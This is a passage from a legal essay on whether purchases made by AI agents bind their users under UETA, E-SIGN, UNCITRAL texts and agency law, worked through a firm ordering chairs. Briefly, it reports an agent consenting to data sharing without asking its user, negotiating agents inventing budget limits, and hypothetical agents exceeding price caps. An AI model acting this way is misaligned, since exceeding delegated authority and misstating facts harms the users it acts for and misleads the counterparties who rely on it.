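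The user of a shopping agent has more control than that sponsor did, because the user sets the task and can usually change it or call it off. The user has no say in how the company trains its model or which shops it favours, but that may not matter much, because control over an agent is never complete. The Restatement's comments, which Kolt quotes, recognise that no agent is "an automaton who mindlessly but perfectly executes commands". A lawyer, for example, is a client's agent even though the client did not supervise the lawyer's education.

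Consent is harder to establish, because providers tend to present themselves as suppliers of software. Desai and Riedl expect their terms to disclaim perfect operation, as software terms usually do. A court can look past the wording to what the company does, but the wording is still evidence that the company did not agree to be anyone's agent. Perplexity argued that it had only supplied a tool, and the Ninth Circuit accepted this for the purposes of the hacking laws. A company that handles the whole purchase from its own servers and advertises that it will negotiate for its users would find that harder to argue.

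If a court treated the provider as an agent, the firm could argue that the provider had exceeded its authority by ordering 60 chairs, and the seller could claim against the provider for acting without authority. That would fill the gap without treating software as a person. The provider would also have to tell the user about payments from sellers and handle the user's affairs with reasonable care.

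The arrangement would have disadvantages for users too. A principal must reimburse an agent for expenses and legal costs the agent incurs while acting within its authority. If a shop sued the provider over a purchase that the user had properly requested, the user might have to cover the provider's legal bill. The duty of loyalty would also be awkward for a provider with more than ten million users. Two of them might each tell it to get the same flat at the lowest rent, and a human letting agent in that position would have to tell both clients about the conflict.

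If a firm downloads an AI model and runs it on its own computers, no outside company is carrying out the task for it. If that software orders 60 chairs instead of 50, the dispute over who pays for the extra ten is between the firm and the seller.

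## How electronic transaction statutes attribute automated acts

A seller trying to enforce a contract made by software may not have to win the argument about whether the software is a tool or an agent, because American legislatures passed rules on such contracts more than 25 years ago. The main text is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA, 1999), which the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws drafted for states to adopt. Every state except New York has adopted it, some with small changes. Congress passed the federal E-SIGN Act in 2000. According to the law firm Proskauer, UETA generally takes precedence over E-SIGN in states that have adopted it, so the federal Act probably matters most in New York.

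Both Acts deal mainly with form. Under UETA, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because it is electronic, but ordinary contract law still determines whether the parties made one and on what terms. The Commissioners wrote that UETA "is NOT a general contracting statute". UETA also leaves in place rules that require someone to act personally. For example, a notary may sign electronically but, in the Commissioners' illustration, must still be in the room with the signer. UETA does not apply to the making of wills.

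### What counts as an electronic agent

Under UETA, an electronic agent is a program or other automated means that someone uses "independently to initiate an action or respond to electronic records", in whole or in part, "without review or action by an individual". The definition doesn't require intelligence, so it covers a stock-control program from 1999 as well as an AI agent that compares forty suppliers before it orders. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*, a 2026 analysis of AI shopping agents, also treats the definition as broad enough to cover them.

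The same software can meet the definition of an electronic agent for one task and not for another. When a Muse user approves a basket, a person has reviewed the purchase. If the software emails a supplier and agrees to a price without asking the user, nobody has reviewed the agreement, and the supplier needs the rules on electronic agents to hold the user to it.

The Commissioners called an electronic agent a tool in their official comments, which explain the Act but are not part of its text. They reasoned that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results, because the tool "has no independent volition of its own". But they also wrote that programs might one day act "autonomously, and not just automatically", by learning from experience, changing their own instructions and devising new ones. If that happened, they wrote, courts could interpret the definition of electronic agent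 "accordingly, in order to recognize such new capabilities".

AI agents arguably do this already, since they make their own plans and can write new programs mid-task. The comment does not explain what "accordingly" means. A court could read it as permission to keep the new software within the definition, or as permission to stop treating it as a tool. The first reading fits the Act better because Section 6 requires courts to interpret the Act to facilitate electronic transactions, and the assumption that a program follows preset rules appears only in the comments, not in the definition.

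### Agreeing to deal electronically

UETA applies only if both parties have agreed to conduct the transaction by electronic means (section 5). The agreement need not be formal, and a court can infer it from their conduct. In the Commissioners' example, Joe hands out a business card with his work email address. Someone who receives the card may reasonably infer that Joe is willing to discuss that business by email, but not necessarily anything else.

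A furniture shop with an online checkout has clearly agreed to sell electronically. Section 5 concerns the medium, which is the same whether a person or a program fills in the form, even if the shop has not agreed to sell to software. A shop that bans AI agents may have a claim for breach of its terms or a reason to reject the order, but it would struggle to argue that it never agreed to deal electronically. It can also refuse to deal electronically in later transactions, and it cannot waive that right by agreement.

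The buyer's agreement to buy electronically is sometimes harder to establish. A firm that tells an AI agent to order chairs online has agreed to buy electronically. But if the firm asked only for a list of suppliers and the agent placed an order anyway, the seller cannot use that order to prove that the firm agreed to buy online, because the firm denies that the order was its own. The seller would need other evidence, such as earlier online orders from the same account.

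### Whose act the order is

Under section 9, an electronic record or signature is attributable to a person "if it was the act of the person". This test is nearly circular, but the comments give three examples of purchase orders that meet it. In the first, a person types their own name on an emailed order. In the second, an employee with authority types the person's name for them. In the third, the person has programmed their computer to order goods when it receives inventory information "within particular parameters", and the computer issues an order with the person's name on it.

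The third example is the closest official guidance on the firm's order for chairs. The Commissioners thought it obvious that such an order is attributable to the computer's owner, and explained that they wanted to prevent anyone from attributing it to the machine. They mentioned authority only for the employee. The computer's order is attributed to the owner because the owner set the computer up to place orders of that kind.

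That reasoning applies easily to a program that reorders bolts when the stock falls below 500, because the owner chose the product, the threshold and probably the supplier. A firm that asks an AI agent for chairs has chosen much less, and the example does not show how much a person must decide in advance for the order to be theirs. But an order that meets every limit the firm set is still the kind of order the firm wanted the software to place.

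The comments also refer to "the person operating or programing the machine", as if these were one person. In 1999 they often were, because a car maker would commission its own ordering system. Now a provider such as OpenAI trains the model and a customer gives it a task. The introduction to the Act supports treating an order the model places as the customer's, since it says the actions of electronic agents "will bind the user of the machine". Proskauer also thinks that UETA makes users responsible by default, but warns that different facts or technology could lead a court to a different conclusion.

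According to the software company TinyFish, a preliminary memorandum to the Act's drafters proposed treating an electronic agent's operations as the user's acts, with defences for lack of authority, malfunction, hijacking and "unpredictable operation". Section 9 does not list these defences, but it leaves other law in place, so a user can still raise any defences available there.

After attributing a record to a person, a court has to determine the record's effect from its context, including any agreement between the parties. In one of the Commissioners' illustrations, A offers by email to buy widgets and B accepts by email, but neither mentions a quantity. Both emails are genuine and include names, but neither party can enforce the deal because the law on sales of goods requires the written record to state a quantity. Similarly, a firm could accept that its AI agent's message is attributable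 to it but argue that the message was only an enquiry.

### Contracts that nobody has read

Section 14 deals with the objection that no human intended to make the particular contract. Under it, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did or the terms they reached. An electronic agent can also form a contract with an individual. The Massachusetts version, the General Court's *Automated transactions; contracts*, is almost identical.

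The comments describe a car maker whose computer sends an order to a supplier's computer, which confirms it and arranges the shipment. If an employee of the supplier reads the order first, only the car maker's side is automated, but section 14 still applies. A shopper who uses an AI agent at an online checkout is like the car maker in the first version, because software acts for both sides.

According to the Commissioners, section 14 prevents anyone from defeating a contract by arguing that no human intended it when the machines made it. They said the intention came earlier, from the "programing and use of the machine". So a firm cannot escape a contract merely because its manager was asleep when its AI agent accepted the seller's offer.

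Section 14 provides only that a contract *may* arise when two programs interact. If the seller's software replies with a different price, the programs may still be negotiating. Ordinary contract law also governs the terms of any contract, so a buyer can object to an unconscionable term whether or not a human saw it.

### What E-SIGN leaves open

The federal rule on electronic agents, in E-SIGN at 15 U.S.C. 7001(h), protects contracts made by software only if the software's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". R. David Whitaker, a lawyer, found that E-SIGN had adopted UETA's definition of an electronic agent with no material change (Whitaker (2001), in *ESIGN & the UETA*).

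Unlike UETA, the sentence contains no rule for when an action is attributable. TinyFish reports that the Senate report on an earlier version of the bill left this to existing common law. A court could therefore attribute an AI agent's order to the firm because the firm used the software, or it could ask whether the order was within the firm's instructions or what the firm had led the seller to believe. All three approaches give the same answer for an order of 50 chairs at $190, but they can differ for an order of 60.

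New York's Electronic Signatures and Records Act does not mention electronic agents. Proskauer suggests that a New York court might fill the gap with E-SIGN or look to UETA and its comments for guidance. The comments would be useful for their examples, but they would not bind a court in a state that never adopted UETA.

### A fax header and an email footer

The firm's order needs a signature as well as attribution. The Uniform Commercial Code, the standard American law on sales of goods, generally requires a written record for sales of $500 or more, signed by the party resisting the contract or by that party's agent. Exceptions include cases where the buyer has received and accepted the goods. But if the firm cancels before it has paid or taken delivery, whether it signed could decide the case.

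UETA accepts almost any electronic "sound, symbol, or process" as a signature, provided that a person executes or adopts it "with the intent to sign the record". UETA defines a person as a human being or a legal entity such as a company, so an AI agent cannot supply that intent. Someone at the firm must have intended to sign, even though nobody there saw the order.

Courts have faced a simpler version of this problem when a machine adds a name automatically. In *Parma Tile v. Estate of Short* (1996), a tile supplier relied on a fax in which a building contractor appeared to guarantee another firm's debt. Nobody had signed the fax, but the contractor's machine had printed the contractor's name at the top of each page. New York's highest court held that the printed name was not a signature, because the machine put it on every page it sent, so it did not show an intention to authenticate that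 particular guarantee.

An English judge decided differently in *Neocleous v Rees* (2019), a dispute over land beside Lake Windermere. The parties' solicitors had settled it by email, but a statute required a contract for the sale of land to have both sides' signatures. One solicitor's email program had automatically added a footer with his name and contact details to the end of his email. The judge held that the footer was a signature because someone had deliberately set up the program to add it and the solicitor knew it would appear. He had also typed "Many thanks" just above it, which suggested that he meant to connect the name with the message.

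The two decisions conflict less than they appear to. A fax header mainly identifies where a fax came from, whereas people customarily put their names at the end of a letter to adopt what they have written. The statutes also differed, since New York's required the guarantor to "subscribe" the document. But the New York judges looked for an intention about the particular document, while the English judge was willing to rely partly on a decision made when someone set up the footer.

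The Commissioners noted that some courts had treated a letterhead on a fax as a signature and others had not, depending on the sender's intention. They added that a header can help to prove who sent a fax even if it is not a signature. In New York, therefore, a name that an AI agent adds automatically might show whose order it was but not satisfy a statute that requires a signature.

*Neocleous* gives limited help to a seller trying to hold a firm to an order placed by its AI agent. The solicitor in that case wrote the email himself and chose to send it, and the machine added only his name. An AI agent may choose the seller, write the order, add the firm's name and send it without anyone at the firm knowing the document exists.

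Yet *Parma Tile* is not a close match either. A fax machine prints the same header on every document it sends, so the header doesn't show whether the sender intends to be bound. A firm that tells an AI agent to buy chairs wants it to place binding orders and expects the firm's name to be on them. That instruction is better evidence of an intention to sign than a fax header is, though it shows an intention to sign chair orders in general rather than a particular order.

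### When an AI agent clicks "I agree"

According to the Commissioners, a customer who clicks "I agree" at the end of an online purchase has signed, because the customer has adopted the process intending to get the goods and be bound to pay for them. If an AI agent clicks the button, the customer has not adopted the process at that moment. The best argument that the customer still signed is that they adopted it earlier, by telling the software to buy something and letting it use their name and account.

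The third purchase-order example supports this argument. The Commissioners treated the name on the computer's order as the owner's electronic signature, even though the owner had not seen the order. They must have thought that a person could intend in advance to sign a series of records. A strict judge could read the definition's intent to sign "the record" as requiring an identified record, but that reading would contradict the example and make many automated orders unenforceable whenever a signature was necessary.

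The provider's intention is a poor substitute for the user's. Proskauer criticises the comment that intention comes from "programming and use", because the programmer and the user may want different things. For example, a provider could design an AI agent to favour the provider's commercial partners, even when their goods are worse value for the user. Proskauer doubts that this alone would release the user from the purchase, since the user still intended to buy the product, but a larger conflict of interest would be harder to dismiss.

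The user's instruction may also cover one click but not the next. TinyFish describes a study accepted to CHI 2026, a human-computer interaction conference, in which researchers asked an AI agent to subscribe to a creator on a mock website. The agent also consented to sharing the user's data for personalised advertising. It had concluded the step was necessary and did not ask the user.

The instruction to subscribe is good evidence that the user intended to pay for the subscription, but weak evidence that the user intended to share data with advertisers, even though the website received a click for both. Section 14 allows a contract to exist even if nobody read the terms, but it does not mean that the user intended to sign everything an electronic agent clicks. A website that needs a particular person's consent should therefore ask that person.

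### The United Nations texts

The 2005 UN Convention on the Use of Electronic Communications in International Contracts contains a rule similar to section 14. Under article 12, a contract does not fail solely because no human reviewed what an automated system did. The Convention is much less helpful on attribution. It dates from when lawyers mostly pictured a business running its own system or having someone run it for the business.

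The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) addressed the question more directly in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, a template for national legislation. It adopted the Model Law in July 2024 and later published it with a guide (UNCITRAL (2025)). The Model Law covers systems whose output is unpredictable as well as those that follow fixed rules. The drafters avoided the words "autonomous" and "decision" so as not to imply that software has a will of its own.

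Article 7 attributes an automated system's action according to any procedure the parties have agreed on. A trading platform's rules might, for example, attribute every order from an account to the account holder. If the parties have not agreed on a procedure, the action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". To identify that person, a court can consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings for the task and who benefited from the action. The person need not have known about each step.

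This is clearer than the American comments, because it directs the court to the person using the system even when another company built and runs it. When a firm sends an AI agent to buy chairs, the user is usually the firm, not the provider. The Model Law leaves any claim the firm may have against the provider to other law. It also does not change agency law, so an employee who runs the software for the firm can bind the firm in the usual way.

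The drafters considered adding a rule for determining a party's state of mind when software acts for it. One suggestion was to look at the system's design and the circumstances in which the party put it into operation, which resembles the American idea of "programing and use". They left the question to judges because national contract laws treat intention and knowledge so differently.

Under article 7, unexpectedness alone does not prevent an action from being attributed to the user. Article 8 limits this rule, but UNCITRAL made it optional because some delegates thought existing law was enough and worried that a special rule would interfere with it. Where a country adopts article 8, the other party may not rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

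Suppose a small café's AI agent offers a wholesaler $19,000 for a single ordinary chair. The café could not reasonably have expected this, and the wholesaler should realise that it is a mistake. If the agent instead pays $230 for a chair that other shops sell at $190, article 8 probably does not help the café, because the wholesaler has no reason to suspect a mistake. It may also become harder to show that a mistake could not reasonably have been expected as people learn how AI agents fail. A provider's warning that its software sometimes orders the wrong item makes a wrong order easier to expect, although the guide accepts that users may not understand technical information about a system.

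The Model Law has had little visible effect on legislation so far. UNCITRAL's (2026) overview of enactments, dated 1 September 2026, has no column for it, which suggests that no country had reported adopting it. It may spread indirectly through the Commonwealth's 2025 Model Law on Digital Trade, which also covers automated contracting and, according to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*, is meant to help member states adopt the newer UNCITRAL texts.

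Businesses can act sooner by agreeing on their own rules. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) sets out terms they could use. The May 2026 version is a working draft for the European Law Institute, which has not approved it.

### The passenger called "still unknown"

In October 2012, Germany's Federal Court of Justice attributed a computer's messages to the company that used it, and did so without relying on a special statute. A man had booked flights online for himself and a companion, typing "noch unbekannt" ("still unknown") in the boxes for the companion's first name and surname. The airline's system accepted this as a name, confirmed both seats and took the fare.

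The court held that a company makes and receives statements through its computer system, so the confirmation was the airline's own statement. But the judges interpreted the booking as a human at the airline could have understood it in good faith, not as the computer had processed it. A human would have seen that the man had not yet chosen his companion, although the booking page required names and warned that customers could not change them later. The court therefore concluded that the airline had made no contract for the second seat.

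This matters when two programs deal with each other. Suppose the firm's AI agent enters "subject to our finance director's approval" in the delivery notes, and the shop's software confirms the order without processing the notes. Under the German approach, the shop cannot rely on how its software processed the order. A judge would ask how a human clerk would have understood the words, and might well decide that the firm had not yet committed itself.

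### Fifty chairs at $190

The firm's AI agent finds an online shop and orders 50 chairs at $190 each, for a total of $9,500. The shop's software confirms the order. The next morning the manager changes her mind and tells the shop that nobody at the firm agreed to buy anything.

In a state that has adopted UETA, the firm will almost certainly lose. The shop agreed to sell electronically by running an online store, and the firm agreed to buy electronically by giving its software the task. The software is an electronic agent, so its order is the firm's act under section 9. The order and the confirmation can form a contract under section 14 even though no human saw either. Because the total is above $500, the shop may also need the firm's signature. The firm's name on the order should be enough, by the reasoning in the purchase-order example.

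A New York court should reach the same result on attribution under E-SIGN, because the firm used the software and the order was within its instructions. Whether the order was signed is less certain in New York because of *Parma Tile*, though the shop can argue that the firm wanted its name on binding orders. The order would also be the firm's under Article 7 of the Model Law and the German approach.

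The shop does not have to prove that it knew about the firm's limits, or even that the firm had any. The firm also cannot escape the purchase over details it left open. If it did not specify a colour and the chairs are bright orange, it has still bought them, whether or not the manager likes them. Article 8 would not help the firm either, since it could reasonably have expected that the chairs might be orange.

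## When the AI agent goes beyond its instructions

The firm had to buy 50 chairs at $190 each because it had asked for chairs at up to $200. Suppose its AI agent instead orders 50 chairs at $260 each. The bill is $13,000, which exceeds the firm's $10,000 limit.

If a human buyer had placed this order, the seller could hold the firm to it by showing that the buyer had actual or apparent authority, that the firm had misled the seller in some other way (estoppel), or that the firm had accepted the order afterwards (ratification). On the orthodox view, software is not a legal agent, so a court would have to apply these rules to an AI agent by analogy. It may well want to, because the electronic transaction statutes give little help with orders outside the user's limits. The comments to UETA attribute an order to a computer's owner when the computer places it "within particular parameters", and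 $260 is outside them.

No court appears to have ruled in 2025 or 2026 on whether a contract made by an AI agent binds the agent's user. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) noted that courts had yet to apply common-law agency principles to autonomous AI systems. The Ninth Circuit's August 2026 ruling on Perplexity's shopping assistant concerned access to Amazon's computers, not purchases. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for a discount that its chatbot had wrongly promised, but TinyFish's *The Load-Bearing Word* points out that this was a tort case. Any answer must therefore be predicted from older law. AAA-ICDR's *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?*, an arbitration body's summary of a paper that its president co-wrote, warns that the results are likely to be costly, fragmented and unpredictable.

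According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), principals who don't want to pay usually argue that there was no agency relationship or that the agent exceeded its authority. The first argument may backfire for a firm that used an AI agent, because if the AI is only a tool, an order placed with it is the firm's own.

### What a reasonable assistant would have understood

Under section 2.01 of the Restatement, reprinted in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent has actual authority if, when acting, the agent reasonably believes from what the principal has communicated that the principal wants the act done. Section 2.02 extends this authority to acts that the instructions imply, since nobody can spell out everything.

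Desai and Riedl give the example of a manager who tells an assistant at 3 p.m. to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by 9 the next morning, and then picks up the phone. The assistant sends it by FedEx for $150, although UPS would have charged $100 and the postal service $75. They think the assistant probably had authority to do this, because the job was urgent, the manager gave no other directions and FedEx is an ordinary choice.

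According to a comment they quote, authority is missing if the agent "did not believe, or could not reasonably have believed" that the instruction covered the act. The agent must therefore have that belief, and it must be reasonable. People disagree about whether AI models believe anything. If a court took the requirement literally, an AI agent might never have actual authority, even to buy chairs at $190. A court would more likely ask only what a competent human assistant would have understood from the same instruction.

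*The Authority Problem*, by the law firm FBT Gibbons, argues that when software infers its authority from ranking logic or statistical models, the inference is harder to evaluate and to connect to anything the principal communicated. That is true of the process inside the software, but a judge can compare the order with the instruction without knowing how the software got from one to the other, just as nobody needs to know why the assistant thought of FedEx first.

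The greater difficulty is that ordinary instructions leave many details unspecified. In one of the law firm's examples, a user tells an AI agent to reorder the usual printer toner. The agent buys a substitute from an unfamiliar seller and pays extra for overnight delivery. The purchase is below the spending limit and fits the platform's rule on substitutes, but it may still be unauthorised, because the office manager may never have agreed to a new supplier or a delivery charge.

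A reasonable reading of an instruction can also be narrower than its words. Desai and Riedl cite a *Washington Post* column from February 2025 about an OpenAI agent that spent $31 on a dozen eggs. A person sent to buy eggs would know that this was too much, even without a price limit. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) compares implied authority with what computer scientists call value alignment, which includes getting a system to do what people want when they specify their objective imperfectly.

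Kolt adds that interpreting an instruction sensibly can mean departing from its explicit terms. If the firm had named a shop that had closed, a good assistant might buy the same chairs elsewhere. But a competent assistant could not read "no more than $200" as permission to pay $260, so the AI agent had no actual authority for this order.

The firm's past conduct could change that. Under a comment to section 2.02, an agent may take into account that the principal knew of similar earlier acts and did not object. Suppose the AI agent had bought chairs three times before, paying $230, $240 and $250 despite a $200 limit each time, and the manager had looked at each invoice and said nothing. A human assistant might reasonably conclude that $200 was only a target.

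The firm may also have changed its instructions. Under section 3.10, a principal's withdrawal of authority takes effect when the agent has notice of it. If the manager lowers the limit from $300 to $200 on a settings page while the software is still using instructions it loaded an hour earlier, it is unclear whether the software has "notice". The seller had nothing to do with the delay, so a court would probably make the firm bear the risk.

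### What the firm showed the seller

Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025) explains that actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably believes, and apparent authority on what the third party reasonably believes. Under section 2.03, the third party's belief must also be traceable to the principal. FBT Gibbons mistakenly calls apparent authority a subset of actual authority. The bar manager had apparent authority even if the owner had privately told her to stop ordering, which would have ended her actual authority to order.

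A spending limit in a prompt therefore does not defeat apparent authority if the seller never saw it. Section 2.06 applies the same idea when the seller does not know there is a principal. A hidden principal cannot rely on private instructions that give the agent less authority than a seller would reasonably have expected if it had known about the principal.

But the seller still needs some sign from the firm. FBT Gibbons' *AI Agents Are Starting to Act Inside the Transaction* observes that online shops treat a click from a logged-in account as authorised because the account holder is usually the person clicking. AI agents make that assumption less reliable. A valid card and login suggest that the bank will pay and that the account is genuine, but they don't show that anyone at the firm wanted chairs at $260.

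An account and a stored card should still be some evidence that the firm authorized a purchase. The firm opened the account with the seller and gave its software the means to use it, which is not very different from giving an employee access to the order book. A history of paid orders is better evidence. If the firm has paid for six purchases that its AI agent made through the account, the seller has good reason to think that the seventh is authorized too. The seller's case is weakest when the software checks out as a guest and types in a card number, because the seller has then seen nothing from the firm except what came through the software.

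Payment companies may supply some of the missing assurance. According to Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), Visa requires a platform whose users order through AI agents to register with the network, verify each user's instruction, enforce controls that reflect what the user delegated, and keep records. A seller that receives an order through such a platform has more reason to think the order is within the user's limits. But section 2.03 requires a sign from the principal, and this assurance comes from the platform. The seller would have to argue that the principal vouched for the platform by choosing it.

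The doctrine also fits badly because it assumes the seller believes someone is acting for the firm. When a shop's website takes an order, often nobody at the shop has any belief about an agent, and the shop may assume that one of the firm's employees clicked the button. A judge could decide that believing the firm was ordering is close enough, or could avoid the problem by calling the software a tool.

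Calling the AI agent a tool would help the seller if the software made claims about its own authority. Suppose it writes to the seller, "I can spend up to $15,000." From a human agent, this statement would help the seller as little as the bar manager's own assurance. But if the software is only a tool, the firm itself has told the seller that the software can spend up to $15,000.

Apparent authority is easier to establish when a business uses an AI system to deal with its customers. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* discusses a customer-service chatbot that gave out an invalid discount code. The owner cancelled the order and refunded the customer's deposit, so the dispute ended without a ruling. The customer could have pointed out that the business had chosen to answer questions through the chatbot, which is a much clearer sign of apparent authority than a stored card.

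Apparent authority can also outlast actual authority. Under section 3.11, it ends only when the seller can no longer reasonably believe that the agent still has actual authority. A firm that tells its AI agent to stop buying should therefore tell its regular suppliers too, or at least disconnect the accounts.

### When the seller has relied on the order

Under the estoppel rule in section 2.05, a firm may be liable to a seller even if it never indicated that someone was its agent. The seller must have believed that the transaction was on the firm's account and justifiably changed its position for the worse as a result. The firm must also have caused that belief intentionally or carelessly, or have known about it and failed to take reasonable steps to correct it.

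This suits AI agents better than apparent authority does, because the seller has to believe only that the order is the firm's. But the seller must also have lost something by relying on the order. A shop can show such a loss if it has sent 50 chairs across the country or turned away another buyer, but probably not if the firm cancels ten minutes after ordering, while the chairs are still in the warehouse.

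The parties would then argue about whether the firm was careless. The firm would say that it had taken care by including a limit in its instruction. The seller could answer that the software was able to exceed a limit in a prompt, whereas a $10,000 limit on the card would have stopped the payment. This answer is good if the firm could easily have set a card limit, but poor if its provider didn't offer one.

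If the shop emails a confirmation and the manager reads it, the shop may not have to prove carelessness. The manager knows that the shop believes it has an order from the firm and is likely to ship the chairs. If she says nothing until they arrive, the firm has failed to correct a belief it knew about. The result is less certain if the confirmation goes to an inbox that only the AI agent checks, though a court may have little sympathy for a firm that set up its ordering so that no person would see the confirmations.

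### Accepting the order afterwards

A firm that ratifies an unauthorised order is in the same position as if it had authorised it from the start (Restatement, sections 4.01 to 4.08). Because the firm chooses after the event, the law is fairly strict about what it must know. DeMott's *Ratification* explains that the principal must know all the material facts and consent to something specific. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *4.7 Ratification*, requires a "conscious and affirmative decision" made with "full and complete knowledge of all relevant events".

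DeMott illustrates this with a 2008 Colorado case, Siener v. Zeff. A lawyer settled a client's injury claim for $25,000 without authority, cashed the cheque and disappeared. The client got $25,000 from a state bar fund that protects clients, and the other driver's insurer argued that by keeping this money he had ratified the settlement. The court held that this was unclear without further investigation of the facts. Nothing in the documents the client had signed indicated that taking money from the fund would mean accepting the settlement.

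Silence alone is not ratification either, even if the principal knows all the facts. But a court can infer consent if the seller has learned from earlier dealings to treat silence as approval, or if the principal keeps the benefit of the deal. So keeping the chairs can ratify the order if the firm knows what it is keeping and the price.

A firm that fails to read its AI agent's log does not know what is in it. If the record alone counted as knowledge, the firm would know about every order as soon as the software logged it, and the knowledge requirement would have no effect. However, Section 4.06 protects a principal only if it was unaware that it lacked the facts. A manager who suspects that the software is overspending and decides not to open the log knows that she lacks facts. If she then puts the chairs to use, a court could find that she accepted the risk.

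In *Agentic...Zombies?*, the law professor David Hoffman describes a large-scale hypothetical. A company gives a procurement agent broad authority, and over a weekend the agent completes 12,000 transactions with hundreds of suppliers. Because of a configuration error, it accepts a clause that requires the company to cover certain supplier losses. On Monday the staff receive the goods and pay the invoices as usual. Hoffman thinks the company may have ratified the clause, and that the rule on wilful blindness would weigh against the company if it claimed not to have known about it.

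This seems too harsh for Monday. The clause is surely a material fact, and a company that doesn't know about the error has not deliberately avoided learning of it. By Friday the position may be different, because once an employee responsible for purchasing has found the clause, every further delivery the company keeps under those contracts is evidence that it accepts them.

A firm may also have a second program that pays invoices. If that program pays $13,000 for the chairs and nobody looks at the invoice, the seller can argue that the payment was the firm's own act under UETA. But an automatic payment is poor evidence of a conscious decision. The firm's argument that it made no such decision would weaken if the charge then appeared on several monthly statements and the firm kept using the chairs.

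Under section 4.07 the firm must ratify the whole order or none of it. Unless the seller agrees, it cannot keep the 50 chairs and pay only $200 for each, or keep 38 for $9,880 and send back the other 12. Ratification also makes the firm responsible for any false statements that led the seller to agree. This could matter a good deal with AI agents. Gervais and Nay ran 100 simulated negotiations between two AI agents over a software licence, and report that the agents made up budget ceilings and cost constraints that were not in their instructions. If the firm's agent had told the seller that a second order for 500 chairs would follow, the firm could not accept the chairs and disown the statement.

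Ratification gives the firm something like a free option, since it can accept the order if chair prices rise and refuse it if they fall. American law limits this advantage by letting the seller withdraw any time before the firm ratifies, but English law does not. In Germany a seller can demand an answer, and a firm that does not reply within two weeks is treated as having refused. A seller that doubts an AI agent's order can therefore protect itself by asking the firm to confirm it.

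### Fifty chairs at $260

Suppose first that the seller knew about the limit because the firm had told it by email that its purchasing software could buy up to 50 chairs at no more than $200 each. The firm should win, because the AI agent had no actual authority to pay $260 and the seller could not reasonably believe that it did. The seller can't rely on estoppel either, because it was not justified in shipping the chairs without asking the firm. The result should be the same if the court calls the software a tool, because under UETA the effect of an order depends on its context, which here includes the firm's email.

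The seller would reply that buyers change their minds. A person who says in March that they will never pay more than $200 but orders at $260 in June has to pay $260. The seller would argue that, if the software is only a tool, the firm's June order likewise replaces its March email. The seller could add that buyers often bluff about their limits, and that the AI agents in Gervais and Nay's experiment did so without being told to. This reply is strong if the limit came up only during bargaining, or if the seller could not tell whether a person had placed the order, but weak if the email's obvious purpose was to tell the seller what the software was allowed to do.

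If the seller knew nothing about the limit, the firm will probably have to pay the $13,000. A court could treat the order as the firm's own act, or find apparent authority in the account, the card and earlier purchases. If the seller has already shipped the chairs, estoppel may also help it. A price of $260 for an office chair gives the seller no reason to suspect a problem.

The firm's best argument is that an order outside the parameters it set is not "the act of the person" under UETA. This argument is strongest if the firm had never dealt with the seller before, because then only the software led the seller to think the firm wanted the chairs. But if the argument were accepted, a seller's rights would depend on a setting the seller could not see. The Act's introduction also makes users answerable for their electronic agents without mentioning limits.

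The firm may dispute the card payment instead of going to court. FBT Gibbons warns that sellers may not be ready for this, because they usually rely on proof of a genuine login, a valid payment and delivery. That evidence can rebut a claim of theft, but not a claim that the buyer's own software exceeded its instructions.

The firm may also be able to pass the loss on. Proskauer discusses a user who asks an AI tool to buy running shoes for under $100, only for the tool to spend £250. The user may be responsible to the shop and then seek compensation from the tool's developer. The developer's terms will probably be an obstacle, since the terms for early AI devices even required users to cover claims arising from their use. Goodwin notes, however, that a payment platform can comply with the card network's rules and still face a customer's claim that the platform exceeded its authority.

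Finally, suppose the manager opens an invoice for 50 chairs at $260 each, a total of $13,000, and then has the chairs unpacked and put at people's desks. The firm will almost certainly have to pay, even if the seller knew about the $200 limit, because the manager knew the material facts and kept the goods. Ordinary contract law gives the same result without relying on agency law, since someone who knowingly uses goods sent at a stated price has normally agreed to pay it.

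The firm's best defence would be to show that whoever read the invoice had no power to approve the purchase. A receptionist who checks a delivery against an invoice does not commit the firm to $13,000. The firm would also have a good defence if it had complained at once and stored the chairs for the seller to collect, since that is not keeping them. It could also argue that it never had the material facts if, for example, the AI agent had agreed to a ten-year maintenance contract that the invoice did not mention. Because the firm cannot ratify only part of a deal, it could then return the chairs when it found out about the contract.

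Keeping the chairs could also weaken any claim against the AI provider. If a court treated the provider as the firm's agent, ratifying the purchase would normally release the provider from liability to the firm, although American law makes an exception if the firm ratified to avoid a loss.

### Should the user always have to pay?

Some lawyers think whoever deploys an AI agent should be responsible for what it does. TinyFish summarises Ayres and Balkin as arguing that a principal cannot escape a contract by pleading ignorance of what its AI agent did. *Artificial Acceptance*, by the English law firm Cripps, similarly tells users that they must accept the risk of using a tool with a degree of autonomy.

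Gervais and Nay give the fullest argument for holding the firm to the deal. Human agents also surprise their principals, and unpredictability has never been a complete defence. A principal that gives an agent more discretion normally takes on more risk. It is also often better placed than the seller to know what its software can and can't do. They argue that letting a firm disown a deal because "the AI went too far" would make it harder for others to rely on deals with that firm.

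Their experiment supports this for broad instructions. The agents negotiated without templates and produced terms that nobody had specified, so a firm that tells software to get the best deal it can should expect some surprises. The experiment is weaker support for holding the firm to $260, because a firm that sets a limit has withheld discretion over price. All 100 negotiations ended in agreement, which Gervais and Nay treat as a sign of reliability, but a buyer might find that worrying because a good negotiator sometimes refuses a deal.

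James Toomey, who teaches contract law at Iowa, takes the opposite view in an article that Hoffman reviews. Toomey imagines one language model offering 1,000 widgets for $1,000 and another accepting. A bystander would think they had made a contract, but Toomey argues that the words may mean nothing, because neither model is trying to communicate, and that the usual reasons for enforcing contracts all refer to what people think and want. He would still enforce an agreement between two people to accept whatever a program produces.

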